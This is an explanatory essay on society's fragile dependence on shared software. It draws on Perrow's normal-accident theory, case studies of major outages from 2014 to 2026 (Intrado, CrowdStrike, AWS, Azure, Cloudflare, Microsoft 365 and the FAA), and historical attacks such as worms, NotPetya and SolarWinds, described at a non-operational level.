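# Society's dependence on software: why it is fragile, why safeguards lag, and what that means for deploying AI

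## What does it mean for a society to depend on software?

Software is the written instructions that a computer follows to do a particular job. Over about sixty years it has spread from payrolls and scientific calculation into the daily running of hospitals, banks, airlines, power grids and government offices, where it does work that clerks, switchboards and mechanical controls used to do. Software reliability engineering is the study of how such systems fail and how to prevent those failures. It overlaps with computer security, which deals with people who break systems on purpose. Engineers in both fields have to account for the many programs that even a simple-looking service usually depends on, most of them written by people its users have never heard of.

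### The layers under one prescription

A doctor on a hospital ward prescribes an antibiotic by picking the drug on a screen and confirming the dose. The order then appears in the hospital pharmacy. A typical prescribing system, which the hospital may think of as one product, depends on at least the following.

| Layer | Its part in the prescription | What the doctor sees if it stops |
|---|---|---|
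| Device | The ward computer, with the software built into its chips | A blank screen |
| Operating system | Runs the other programs and controls the disk, screen and network connection | A computer that will not start |
| Open-source libraries | Ready-made pieces of code, free for anyone to reuse, for jobs such as encrypting the connection | A prescribing program that crashes |
| Name lookup (DNS, the Domain Name System) | Turns the name of the hospital's server into the numerical address that computers use | "Server not found", although the server is running |
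| Login service | Checks who she is and what she may prescribe | A rejected password |
| Cloud provider | Rents out the distant computers that hold the patient's record | A record that will not open |

Each row is a dependency under the standard definition from John Rushby's *Critical System Properties* (1993), in which one component depends on another if it can be correct only when the other is. The components in different rows also depend on each other. The login service may run on the cloud provider's computers, and the ward computer has to look up the login service's address before anyone can sign in, so a fault in name lookup can appear to the doctor as a login problem.

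### One failure and the words for it

*The Coming Software Apocalypse*, an article by the journalist James Somers (2017) in The Atlantic, describes how a simple software failure cut off 911 service. The company Intrado routed emergency calls to 911 dispatchers around the United States. A program on its server in Englewood, Colorado, counted the calls and used the count to give each one a unique number. Intrado's programmers had capped the count at a number in the millions. Shortly before midnight on 10 April 2014, the count passed that limit and the program began to reject new calls. Washington State had no 911 service for six hours. The outage affected dispatch centres serving 11 million people, some as far away as Florida.

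The ceiling was a *fault*, a mistake in a program or its configuration. Faults can lie dormant for years, and this one had done no harm while the count was lower. The *failure*, the moment a system stops delivering the service its users need, came when callers started to hear a busy signal. Designers can sometimes catch a problem before a fault leads to a failure, but Intrado's programmers had not foreseen this one and had built no alarm for it, so it took until morning to trace the busy signals to Englewood. The *patch*, the change that removes a fault, changed one number.

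Nobody attacked Intrado. But if an outsider had learned about the ceiling and had been able to place enough calls to reach it when he chose, the fault would also have been a *vulnerability*. A vulnerability is a fault that an attacker can use to make a system do something its owner did not intend. The outsider's working method of flooding the line would have been an *exploit*.

*Availability* is the share of time that a service works. A service that is down for six hours in a year is available 99.93% of the time. A target of 99.9% allows nearly nine hours of downtime a year, so a whole state could lose its emergency line for a night and the operator could still meet the target. The percentage doesn't show which hours were lost or what else was down at the time. Availability also falls as a service depends on more layers. If a prescription depends on six layers that are each available 99.9%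 of the time, fail independently, and have no backups, the whole system is available about 99.4% of the time (0.999⁶), which means about 52 hours of downtime a year.

### When use becomes dependence

Many organisations use software without depending on it, but the emergency-call system depended on its software in three ways. First, when the program stopped, the service stopped. Second, the older way of doing the work was gone. Somers recounts that local centres once handled emergency calls themselves, with outages that were small and easy to diagnose, until mobile phones and the prospect of texting or sending video to a dispatcher led to a more complex system that relied on the internet. Third, switching to a neighbouring centre didn't help, because centres in several other states relied on the same server.

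The same test applies to the hospital. If it keeps paper drug charts and has nurses who have practised with them recently, it can continue prescribing, more slowly, when its prescribing system fails. Without the charts, it has to stop prescribing or improvise. Sending patients to the next hospital may not help if that hospital rents from the same cloud provider.

Official statistics measure the use of software much better than dependence on it. Eurostat's *Digitalisation in Europe* (2026) reports that 53% of EU businesses bought cloud services in 2025, including 85% of large businesses and 52% of small and medium-sized ones. Among the businesses that buy cloud services, 85% use them for email and about 72% for office software. Fewer use them for core systems. According to EUbusiness, which reported Eurostat's figures in more detail, 45.5% keep their database in the cloud and 28.2% rent computing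 power to run their own software. Those are roughly a quarter and a seventh of all EU businesses. Eurostat also found that 74% of internet users banked online in 2025, up from 56% in 2015.

These figures count buyers and what they buy but don't break purchases down by supplier, so they can't show how many businesses would stop together if one provider did. The evidence on concentration is patchier and comes from other layers of software. Prospect's *When monoculture leads to monofailure* estimates that about 73% of the world's desktop computers run Microsoft Windows. Somers found that JavaScript software written by one programmer, John Resig, was running in over half of all websites. In business systems, the sociologist Charles Perrow (2011), in *Software Failures, Security, and Cyberattacks*, pointed to one IBM product, CICS, that ran cash machines, card transactions, travel reservations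 and parts of the control systems of utilities. Competing banks may therefore run on the same code even if everything their customers can see is different.

### Accidents that no one can foresee

Perrow had by then spent three decades studying accidents in complicated systems, beginning with the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. *Normal Accidents* (Perrow, 1999), the updated edition of his 1984 book, traces a class of accidents to two conditions.

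One is complex interaction, where parts of the system can affect each other in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot see or quickly understand. Rushby, who applied Perrow's scheme to computers, gave the example of fuel in an aeroplane, which feeds the engines but also shifts the plane's balance depending on how it is distributed among the tanks. Intrado's counter also had two roles. It looked like simple record-keeping, but the program also needed it to number each call, so a limit on the counter could stop calls from going through.

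The other condition is tight coupling. The parts of a tightly coupled system have no slack between them, so a change in one quickly changes the others and people have no time to step in. The old telephone network was loosely coupled, because an exchange could usually send a call by another route. Perrow argued that when a system meets both conditions, small failures will eventually combine into an accident that no one could have foreseen or prevented. He called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's design, even though they may be rare.

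Perrow concluded that extra safeguards can cause accidents of their own, because they add parts that interact with the rest of the system. In 1966 a piece of zirconium, fitted inside the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan as an extra safety feature, broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. Perrow thought that societies should not build systems of this kind at all if an accident would be catastrophic.

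Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, accepted Perrow's two conditions but rejected his conclusion. They argued that he considered only one engineering remedy, redundancy, which does add complexity. Engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify a design or loosen the coupling. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers split the sky into separate sectors and keep aircraft far enough apart that a controller can correct a mistake in time. Designers can also limit harm without predicting every accident, just as a ship can carry lifeboats without a list of all the ways it might sink.

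The Intrado outage seems to fit their view better than Perrow's. It met both of his conditions, but a programmer who remembered the ceiling could have estimated roughly when the count would reach it, and Intrado owned a backup router that would have restored service almost at once if the switch to it had been automatic. All of this is easier to see afterwards. Perrow moved partway toward their view when he wrote about software. In the 2011 article he blamed managers who choose integrated designs, in which everything connects to everything, over modular ones, whose parts connect only at narrow, well-defined points. Integrated designs are often cheaper and quicker to build. He cited research in which a major rewrite of Mozilla made it more modular than a version of Linux, the open-source operating system, so Mozilla's developers could evidently change how tightly its parts were coupled.

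It is less clear how much the theory predicts. Rushby conceded that a statement such as "safety goes with loose coupling" cannot be falsified in the strict scientific sense, though he found the scheme useful for seeing which design goals conflict. In 2011 Perrow predicted a software failure that would kill 1,000 people or more, perhaps within five or ten years, but none occurred in the following ten years. His description of the internet in the same article as a "remarkably robust distributed system" has held up better.

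### An old worry

Programmers worried about society's dependence on software long before most people had used a computer. In October 1968, more than fifty specialists from eleven countries met in Garmisch, Germany, for a conference sponsored by NATO's Science Committee, with the deliberately provocative title "software engineering". *Software Engineering* (Naur and Randell, 1969) reports the meeting largely in the speakers' own words. One speaker, d'Agapeyeff, imagined a hospital with all its applications on one computer. He drew its software as an inverted pyramid, with control programs at the bottom and the hospital's own programs across the top, and warned that the whole structure was highly sensitive to changes underneath. Two others, David and Fraser, saw "a widening gap between ambitions and achievements" at a time when a malfunction could already be a matter of life and death.

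The meeting is famous for declaring a "software crisis", but the participants agreed less than that suggests. Kolence disliked the word "crisis" and said that large systems were the problem, while payroll and sorting programs were fine. Buxton said that 99% of computers worked tolerably well and that the concern was with a "sensitive edge" of uses that mattered a great deal to society. In *Crisis, What Crisis?* (2010), the historian Thomas Haigh found the exact phrase "software crisis" only in the editors' text, not in their quotations from participants. He credits the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra with spreading it in the 1970s. Haigh also notes that almost everyone present came from research, and that the people who ran computing departments in ordinary organisations were absent.

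The 1968 report is therefore decent evidence that the builders of the largest systems felt out of their depth, but poor evidence about software in general. Brian Randell, one of the report's editors, made a similar distinction half a century later in *Fifty Years of Software Engineering*. He wrote that the packaged software industry, which did not exist in 1968, has been very successful, while some large one-off projects still suffer from the old problems.

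Nancy Leveson, the MIT safety researcher who co-wrote the reply to Perrow, says engineers are trying to build systems "beyond our ability to intellectually manage". Engineers could once test a control system exhaustively, she told Somers. The electromechanical equipment that kept trains apart at a crossing had so few possible configurations that a few sheets of paper could describe them all. Software has no such limit, because a program a thousand times more complex takes up no more room and anyone with access can change it easily. Her concern is less with typing errors than with mistakes about what the software should do. Intrado's program ran exactly as its programmers had written it, but what they had written was wrong for the job. Rushby reported that tests of the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft found 197 faults with potentially serious effects. Only 3 were coding errors, and the other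 194 lay in the specifications, the statements of what the software should do.

### Two claims to test

Two separate claims run through this history, and one could be true without the other.

Shared software can make failures coincide. Physical parts wear out at different times, so a second engine protects against the loss of the first. Rushby explained that a software fault produces a failure every time its triggering conditions arise, so a second copy of the same program also fails if it meets the same conditions. Engineers call this a common-mode failure. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks on a single day. *The CrowdStrike Outage and Market-Driven Brittleness* (Raghavan and Schneier, 2024) then described the internet's infrastructure as full of single points of failure. However, Perrow had argued in 2011 that variety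 had so far kept any one fault from reaching everybody, because organisations share a few standards but run millions of different combinations of servers, firewalls and settings.

The other claim is that the ability to build software has outgrown the ability to assure it, meaning to establish that it is safe and does what it should. This is now an official position in the United States. The country's cybersecurity agency, CISA, wrote *Closing the Software Understanding Gap* (2025) with the National Security Agency and two defence research bodies. The report blames decades of investing more in producing software than in understanding it, and asserts that the gap is widening at an accelerating rate. NASA's report of the same title (2026) applies this diagnosis to space missions. But the CISA report is a call to action, and it supports the claim about acceleration with a list of serious incidents,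 which can multiply simply because there is more software in more places. Showing that assurance has fallen behind would require knowing what the available safeguards achieve in practice, and whether harm has grown faster than the amount of software in use.

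## How does one fault stop services across the world?

The companies behind the largest recent outages employ some of the best software engineers in the world, and nobody was attacking them at the time. Most later published detailed accounts of what went wrong, which describe several ways a single fault can stop services in many places. A supplier can send a bad update to all its customers at once, or automation that many services share can break the systems it maintains. A faulty settings change can reach a whole network in minutes. When a few servers fail, their work can overload the rest.

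### One update for everyone

CrowdStrike, which released the faulty update of July 2024, sells a program called Falcon that monitors computers for signs of attack. On Windows, part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can monitor what other programs are doing. But a crash in the kernel stops the whole computer.

CrowdStrike releases new versions of Falcon gradually, and customers can choose to stay a version or two behind. It also sends out small data files that describe the latest attack methods. In July 2024 these files still went to every customer at once, because speed matters against a new attack and because CrowdStrike classed them as configuration data, not code.

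CrowdStrike sent one of these files at 04:09 UTC on 19 July. According to its root-cause analysis, published that August, the file required Falcon to check 21 pieces of information about an event, but Falcon's own code supplied only 20. When Falcon tried to read the twenty-first, it read memory past the end of the list, and Windows crashed. Many machines crashed again each time they restarted.

The mismatch had arrived five months earlier, in February, with a new version of Falcon. Several earlier files had done no harm because they accepted any value in the twenty-first place, so Falcon never read that place. The developers' tests had used the same kind of file. CrowdStrike had also written its Content Validator, the program that inspects each file before release, on the assumption that Falcon supplied 21 values, so the bad file passed. Falcon itself did not check the length of the list.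 Finally, CrowdStrike did not give these files a *staged rollout*, in which a change goes to a few users first and to more only if nothing goes wrong. A staged rollout alone would probably have prevented the worldwide outage, since the first machines to receive the file crashed almost at once.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million Windows machines had crashed by then, less than 1% of those in use. But CrowdStrike sells mainly to large organisations, so many of them were at check-in desks and on hospital wards. Withdrawing the file did little for machines that had already crashed, because most could not stay running long enough to fetch the correction. Technicians had to start each of these in a special mode and delete the file by hand.

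### A fault in shared automation

On the night of 19 October 2025, other programs could not reach DynamoDB, a database run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider. Its servers were running normally, but a fault in name lookup kept programs from finding its address. Many of Amazon's other services store their own records in DynamoDB.

Amazon's summary of the disruption describes two programs that normally keep the database's name up to date. As machines are added and removed, the Planner keeps working out which addresses the name should point to and writes each answer as a plan. The Enactor then puts the plans into effect. Amazon runs three independent copies of the Enactor so that updates can continue if one fails.

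That night one Enactor was running very slowly. It checked that its plan was newer than the one in force, but before it applied the plan, another Enactor installed a much newer one. The slow Enactor then overwrote the newer plan with its old one. The faster Enactor next ran its routine cleanup, which deletes plans that are many generations out of date, and deleted the plan that had just come into force. DynamoDB's name now pointed to no address, and the automation was in a state that it could not repair.

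Engineers call this kind of fault a race condition, because the result depends on which of two processes finishes first. Race conditions are hard to find by testing, since they cause failures only when the timing is exactly wrong. Amazon's three Enactors protected the service against losing one, but having more than one also made the race condition possible.

Staff restored the addresses by hand after about two and a half hours, but the outage continued. Amazon also rents out computers, and the system that manages the physical servers behind them holds a short lease on each server, which it renews using DynamoDB. The leases had expired while the database was unreachable. When the database came back, the system tried to renew them all at once, which took so long that leases expired again before it finished. Engineers had to hold back new requests and restart parts of the system. The rental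 service fully recovered about 14 hours after the addresses vanished.

Amazon divides its cloud into regions so that a failure in one leaves the others running. This safeguard mostly worked, since the fault struck only the region in Northern Virginia. But many companies kept everything in that region, and some of Amazon's worldwide functions relied on it too. Amazon switched off the Planner and Enactor everywhere while it worked on a fix.

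### Settings that spread in minutes

Microsoft's cloud, Azure, failed nine days later. Microsoft's *MO1181369* (2025), a notice to customers, dates the failure from 15:45 UTC on 29 October to 00:05 the next morning and attributes it to a faulty configuration change, which alters a program's settings but not the program itself. Boston University's *RESOLVED* (2025), a notice to people on its campus, identifies the affected part as Azure Front Door, a network of servers that receives users' requests and passes them to the right service.

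Microsoft had an automatic check to block bad settings, but a defect in the check let the faulty ones through, according to the company's preliminary review, which CRN covers in *Microsoft’s Eight-Hour Azure Outage*. Its engineers froze further changes and restored the last settings known to work in phases. They reloaded the servers slowly so that the first ones back would not have to handle all the traffic.

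Cloudflare, which filters and speeds up traffic for roughly a fifth of the world's websites, had a similar failure on 18 November 2025 and explained it in more detail. One of its programs distinguishes human visitors from bots using a file that lists the traits to look for. Cloudflare rebuilds this file every five minutes and sends it to its whole network, because bot operators change tactics quickly.

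That morning an engineer changed the access permissions on a database. As a side effect, the query that builds the file began to return many entries twice, and the file doubled in size. The program that reads it had a limit of 200 traits, well above the 60 or so it was using. The new file exceeded that limit, so the program crashed and visitors to many websites saw an error page. Intrado's emergency-call system had stopped in a similar way in 2014, when a counter passed its limit.

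The failure was hard to diagnose because Cloudflare's network kept recovering and failing again. Only part of the database had received the new permissions, so the file, rebuilt every five minutes, was sometimes good and sometimes bad. The engineers first suspected an attack. They eventually stopped the rebuilds and restored an old file, and most traffic was flowing about three hours after the trouble began. Cloudflare conceded that it should check the files it generates as strictly as those from customers.

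Cloudflare was still working on its remedies on 5 December when another settings change exposed a different old fault. The system that sent the change did not roll it out in stages, so it reached all of Cloudflare's servers within seconds. For about 25 minutes, customers who account for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare handles got errors.

### A cascade: Microsoft 365 in November 2026

On 12 and 13 November 2026, most users of Microsoft 365, the bundle that includes Outlook and Teams, could not open their email. IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) reports that the outage lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes. In Britain it affected hundreds of hospitals, doctors' practices and community health services, and some staff went back to paper records. According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Issues 'Code Red' After Historic Outlook and Teams Outage*, Jason Henderson, who runs the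 division responsible, told staff that no incident in the history of Exchange Online, the email service, had affected customers more.

The fault was in a gateway, a large group of servers that requests pass through on their way to a service. Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive vice-president, described what happened in a post on 16 November, which ETV Bharat's *Hidden Soft Error, Heavy Load Among 3 Factors Caused Microsoft Outage* (2026) reproduces in full. Microsoft keeps two gateways and builds them differently so that one fault should not disable both. Teams and many other services can switch between them, but Exchange Online cannot, "for scale reasons". Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) calls this limitation the uncomfortable lesson of the outage.

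In July 2026 Microsoft began installing a Windows fix that it had written only for these gateway servers. It widened the rollout over several weeks, saw no problems, and ran the fix worldwide for more than three months. But the fix contained a defect that could cause lock contention, in which many tasks wait for the same shared resource and work stalls (iTnews, *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage*). Under heavy load, the waiting tasks used up a server's processor time and memory until the server stopped responding.

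Microsoft's load tests, which are meant to find such problems, missed this one for two reasons. The mix of test traffic differed from real traffic, and most of the test machines were weaker models with fewer cores, the parts of a processor that work on tasks side by side. With more cores, more tasks compete for the shared resource at once, so the newest and most powerful servers, which Microsoft had tested least, were the most likely to freeze.

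Then three ordinary events coincided. At 01:07 UTC on 12 November, a routing problem in the eastern United States made Teams requests time out, so Teams switched automatically to the gateway that Exchange Online uses. Nearly 14% of that gateway's capacity was out of service. Lamanna blamed this on an unrelated issue from the day before, but Microsoft's final *Post Incident Report* (2026), dated 20 November, attributes it to planned maintenance. The third event was the North American working day, when traffic peaks. According to the final report, the gateway could normally have handled all three together and failed only because of the defect.

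The servers began to seize up at 16:20 UTC. Microsoft's traffic system sent users to servers that were still healthy, as it normally does, and those seized up too. Most of the servers had seized up in less than two hours. Lamanna wrote that more than 80% of servers were unresponsive at the worst point but didn't name a region, and some news reports took him to mean the whole world. According to IBTimes UK and El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026), the final report gives that figure for North America alone.

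The failure spread beyond North America, although barriers within the gateway should have contained it. The gateway consists of thousands of units of capacity, grouped into regions. Lamanna called the barriers between regions bulkheads, after the walls that divide a ship's hull. He attributed their failure to "a separate issue" that he did not describe. Once North America ran out of working servers, its traffic moved to other regions, and the failures spread with it.

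### The arithmetic of a cascade

A small example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose a gateway has 100 servers, each able to handle one unit of work, and 75 units arrive. The numbers are illustrative, except for the 14% of capacity that Microsoft was missing.

| Situation | Working servers | Units of work | Load on each server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal day | 100 | 75 | 75% |
| 14 servers go offline | 86 | 75 | 87% |
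| 10 units arrive from another service | 86 | 85 | 99% |
| 5 more servers fail | 81 | 85 | 105% |
| Only half the servers are left | 50 | 85 | 170% |

Neither setback is dangerous alone. With 14 servers missing, the rest run at 87% of capacity, and with 10 extra units spread over all 100 servers, the load is 85%. Together they bring the load to 99%, and losing five more servers overloads the rest. This starts a cascading failure, in which each failure makes the next more likely because fewer machines share the same work.

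In the example, the gateway would have survived at 99% load if no more servers had failed. Microsoft's defect in effect lowered the load at which a server fails. If servers fail at 95% instead of 100%, each setback is still harmless by itself, but the two together start the cascade even if nothing else goes wrong. An operator who checked only the nominal capacity would have seen nothing wrong.

Recovery is slow for the same reason. If 20 servers restart while 85 units of work are waiting, each gets more than four times the work it can handle and fails again. Users who keep pressing "refresh" add to the queue. Operators can stop these repeated failures by refusing some of the work, which engineers call load shedding. In the example, 81 servers could cope if the gateway turned away 5 of the 85 units. About one request in seventeen would get an error, and the rest would go through.

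### Why Microsoft took most of a day to recover

Microsoft's engineers took three hours to work out what kind of problem they had. At 19:20 UTC they concluded that the problem was the number of missing servers and not a surge in traffic, according to El Cronista. Amanda Silver, another Microsoft executive, described a "fog of war" in an internal memo, with diagnostic data scattered across several tracking systems. The engineers exchanged more than 11,000 messages in 11 separate Teams chats, according to internal memos reported by IBTimes UK.

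The usual remedy for a bad change is a *rollback*, a return to the previous version. Microsoft's rollback tools are suited to changes that go wrong soon after release, and they could not quickly reverse one from July. The automatic recovery system did not help either, because Microsoft had not designed it for the loss of so many servers. Engineers had to write an update that restored the old behaviour, then take each server out of service, restart it, install the update, restart it again and put it back. They began at 07:20 UTC on 13 November and worked in large batches, sometimes more than half a region at a time, so that a few returning servers would not have to handle the backlog alone.

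Email itself held up fairly well. Mail systems hold a message and try again if the recipient's server does not answer, and Microsoft extended the retry period from 24 to 48 hours. It eventually delivered all the business messages in its queues, though some messages to consumer mailboxes inactive for over a month expired. In Perrow's terms, mail delivery is loosely coupled, with enough slack to absorb a day's delay, while the gateway had very little slack.

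This case also fits Perrow's warning that safeguards can cause accidents. Moving Teams to another gateway and redirecting users to healthy servers were meant to keep the service running, and both helped bring it down. But Microsoft's planned changes follow the advice of Perrow's critics, who wanted engineers to loosen the coupling. Windows Central's *Microsoft reveals how a hidden software defect spiraled* (2026) lists smaller failure zones, separate partitions of gateway capacity, load shedding, faster recovery, a new way of distributing traffic that should prevent cascades, and a different response by Teams when its own gateway has trouble.

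If the 100 servers in the example were partitioned into four sealed groups of 25, an overload could take down only the group where it began, but that group could not use the other groups' spare capacity. Small problems may become more frequent as large ones become rarer. Microsoft has not finished the work, and 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026) notes that the steps run into 2027 and some have no date.

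Microsoft also aims to resolve future incidents worldwide within an hour. Henderson wants urgent security fixes to go from detection to safe deployment everywhere within an hour too, although one recent urgent fix took five or six days. An hour leaves little time for the staged rollout that CrowdStrike's file should have had.

### A router in Arkansas

A little over four hours after the Microsoft outage ended, a different network failed and the United States stopped all departing flights. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs the country's air traffic control, ordered the ground stop at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time on 13 November 2026 and lifted it at 8:15 p.m.

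The FAA's network still contains much old equipment. L3Harris, the contractor that operates the network, was replacing copper lines with optical fibre and installing a router at a remote radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas. Travel Noire's *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide* (2026) reports the account that the FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, gave Congress on 1 December. Technicians failed to install the router on 21 October. When a technician returned on 13 November, the main fibre line had an unnoticed defect. The technician had trouble configuring the router but continued, and excessive traffic entered the network through a backup copper line.

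Older equipment elsewhere began receiving about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds and became unstable. Controllers at 17 of the 22 regional centres lost some of their radar feeds and radio links to aircraft, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*. The work in El Dorado also appeared to trigger problems at a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, where new equipment had been installed about three weeks earlier. To stabilise the network, L3Harris blocked traffic from both sites, and the FAA turned off the broadcasting function on the routers there and on about 60 similar ones.

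Counts of cancelled flights vary by source and period. The FAA gives about 12,462 for 13 November, of which major airlines cancelled 9,082. The tracking company FlightAware counted 9,132, a figure cited by ABC News and repeated in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide*. That is close to the FAA's figure for major airlines, so FlightAware's count and the FAA's total may differ because they cover different sets of operators. Reuters reported more than 18,000 cancellations over three days. The ground stop did not cause all of these cancellations.

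It did keep people safe. About 3,500 aircraft were in the air when it began, and controllers landed them using the radios and radar that still worked. Controllers can hold new flights on the ground while they land those already in the air, which is a crude form of load shedding.

The cause is less settled here than in the other cases. L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router and said it had asked the manufacturer to modify the software. Hewlett Packard Enterprise told the Associated Press that it had received no such request. The transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, had said that L3Harris had done this kind of maintenance "thousands of times" without trouble. On 2 December he asked for an independent investigation of how L3Harris manages the network and an audit of the FAA's oversight.

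### What the outages have in common

In each case, a routine change triggered a dormant fault, and a measure that should have contained the damage failed.

| Outage | Dormant fault | Routine change | What failed to contain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Falcon supplied 20 values, not 21 | A new data file | The Content Validator |
| AWS, October 2025 | A race between two Enactors | An update of addresses | The check that a plan is newer |
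| Azure, October 2025 | A defect in the check on new settings | A configuration change | The same check |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | A limit of 200 traits | New database permissions | The handling of oversized files |
| Microsoft 365, November 2026 | Lock contention under heavy load | Maintenance and a shift of Teams traffic | The bulkheads between regions |
| FAA, November 2026 | A weakness in the network's design | A router installation | The backup line, which carried the flood |

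The last column contains only failed barriers partly because of which outages become famous. When a barrier holds, the fault stops a few machines for a few minutes and nobody outside the company hears of it. We can therefore infer little from these six failures about how often barriers fail. Lamanna told colleagues that the gateway had been through "roughly ten years' worth of acceptable failures", which suggests that, at Microsoft at least, barriers had held many times.

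No single remedy would have worked in all six cases. A staged rollout would probably have stopped CrowdStrike's file after it reached a few thousand machines, and Cloudflare's after a few servers. Microsoft staged its July fix over several weeks, but this did not reveal the defect, because the combination of load and missing servers that triggered it did not occur until November.

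## How do attackers turn the same dependence into harm?

The outages of 2024 to 2026 began with dormant faults that nobody meant to trigger. Attackers look for such faults, now often with the help of AI, and choose when to exploit them. Engineers rely on backups because a main system and its backup will rarely fail on the same night if they fail independently, but an attacker who can reach both can disable both at once. Ransomware groups often attack the backups first.

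Timing can matter as much as the fault itself. In December 2025 an attack halted parcel deliveries by France's postal service days before Christmas, according to the Associated Press' *Pro-Russian hackers claim cyberattack on French postal service* (2025). A pro-Russian group called Noname057 claimed responsibility, though its claim is not proof. The timing would have suited any attacker who wanted the French public to notice.

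Attackers also look for the component whose loss would hurt most. In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) argued that an attack can threaten a whole society if its target is unique and indispensable, or if it spreads uncontrollably from one machine to the next. They worried less about unique targets, such as the computer that handles 911 calls, because a country can concentrate its experts around them, and they thought advanced countries had largely done so. Intrado's 2014 outage was an accident, but it suggests they were too hopeful.

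### The monoculture argument

Geer and colleagues were mainly concerned about Microsoft Windows, which by one estimate made up 94% of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002. Nearly all Windows computers had the same vulnerabilities, so a program that could break into one could use the same method on the next. Spare computers of the same kind would be vulnerable to the same attack. Geer and colleagues wanted governments to break up this monoculture, as a farmer grows several crops so that one blight cannot destroy them all. The trade association that published their work had long campaigned against Microsoft, but it said they had reached their conclusions independently.

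A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine without human help. In *Modeling and Automated Containment of Worms*, Sellke, Shroff and Bagchi treat its early spread as a family tree. If each infected machine tries *M* others at random, and a share *p* of them is vulnerable, it infects *M* × *p* new machines on average. They prove that the worm is certain to die out if this average is 1 or less. Above 1, it may still die out by chance, but otherwise it grows until it runs short of vulnerable machines.

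Suppose that a worm starts on 100 machines and that each infected machine tries 20 others before someone cleans it.

| Share of machines that are vulnerable | New infections per infected machine | New infections in the fifth round |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.8 | 33 |
| 6% | 1.2 | 249 |
| 45% | 9 | 5.9 million |
| 90% | 18 | 189 million |

The threshold in this example is 5%, so stopping the worm by variety alone would take about twenty equally common systems. A country that replaced half its Windows machines with something else, cutting Windows' share from 90% to 45%, would still have an epidemic. But the replacements would survive, and Geer and colleagues cared most about survival.

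A worm's spread depends on the share of machines that are vulnerable, which can be much smaller than the share that run the software. If 90% of machines run the same system but 95% of those have the patch, only 4.5% are vulnerable and the worm dies out. Bruce Schneier, who co-wrote the 2003 report, revisited it in 2010 in *Software Monoculture*. He noted that the Storm worm had reached between 1 and 10 million of more than a billion possible victims, and attributed this limited spread to patching and the sort of variety that Perrow described. He added that variety is expensive, and that two systems are little better than one.

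A worm can spread widely even if only a small share of internet addresses belong to vulnerable machines, as long as it tries enough of them. Code Red infected more than 359,000 machines in under 14 hours in July 2001 by trying addresses at random. Only about one possible address in 12,000 belonged to a vulnerable machine, but an infected computer could easily try more addresses than that. Sellke and colleagues therefore proposed limiting how many different addresses a computer may contact over a period of weeks. With a limit of 10,000, they calculated a 99% chance that Code Red would have infected fewer than 360 machines.

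### Which attacks diversity stops

In 2007 the US Air Force was about to put nearly identical software on all its new desktop computers, and it asked experts at a workshop whether this was wise. Their report, *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008), sorts attacks by the kind of mistake they exploit.

A configuration attack exploits a mistake in how someone set up a computer. Uniform software helps here because experts can work out one safe setup and lock it in place everywhere. A technology attack exploits a programming or design error. Uniformity makes this kind of attack worse, and it is the kind Geer and colleagues had in mind. A trust attack exploits the trust between machines on the same network. Variety makes this kind easier because the attacker has many different systems to try and needs to break into only one to reach the rest.

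Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, concluded that a monoculture is a sensible defence if it comes with automated diversity, in which each computer runs the same program but arranges it differently, for example by placing its parts at random positions in memory. An exploit that relies on finding something in a particular place then usually fails, but the program usually crashes, so the defence turns a break-in into an outage. That may be a good trade for an office but a poor one for a system that controls aircraft. The workshop behind the paper also had no data on how common each kind of attack was, and it advised proceeding with the monoculture because participants believed that configuration attacks were the most common.

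Later simulations gave some support to sceptics of software diversity. Chen, Garcia-Lebron and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Cybersecurity Effectiveness of Software Diversity*, found that mixing software does not always make a network safer, because a badly written alternative gives attackers another way in. Calculations that assume different versions never share vulnerabilities also overstate how much diversity hinders attackers.

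The two sides were partly answering different questions. Birman and Schneider were advising one organisation, which may well be safer with a single setup that its staff understand. Geer and colleagues were worried about a whole society, which is better off if its hospitals and banks do not all use the same system. No single hospital has much reason to choose an unusual system for the sake of the others.

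### A trusted update: NotPetya and SolarWinds

On 27 June 2017, attackers spread a program that researchers named NotPetya across Ukraine through M.E.Doc, an accounting package that many companies there used to file their taxes. The attackers had been inside the supplier's update system since at least April. NotPetya scrambled files and demanded a ransom, but the demand was a disguise, because paying gave victims no practical way to recover their files.

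Once inside a company, NotPetya spread by exploiting a Windows vulnerability that Microsoft had patched in March and by stealing passwords from infected machines to log in to others. Patching had lowered the share of vulnerable machines in the calculation above, but the stolen passwords raised it again because they also worked on fully patched computers. Multinational companies with an office in Ukraine, including the shipping group Maersk, lost computers around the world because their internal networks connected their offices. The United States and Britain blamed Russian military intelligence in 2018, and US prosecutors charged six of its officers in 2020. Russia denied involvement.

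The attackers who broke into the American company SolarWinds used the same route, but for espionage. In 2020 they hid code in updates to Orion, a program that large organisations use to manage their networks. About 18,000 customers installed the updates. The attackers, whom the US government identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service, went further into about 100 companies and nine federal agencies and spied on them for months. They damaged very little, but they could have used the same access for sabotage, so the harm depended more on their aims than on any barrier.

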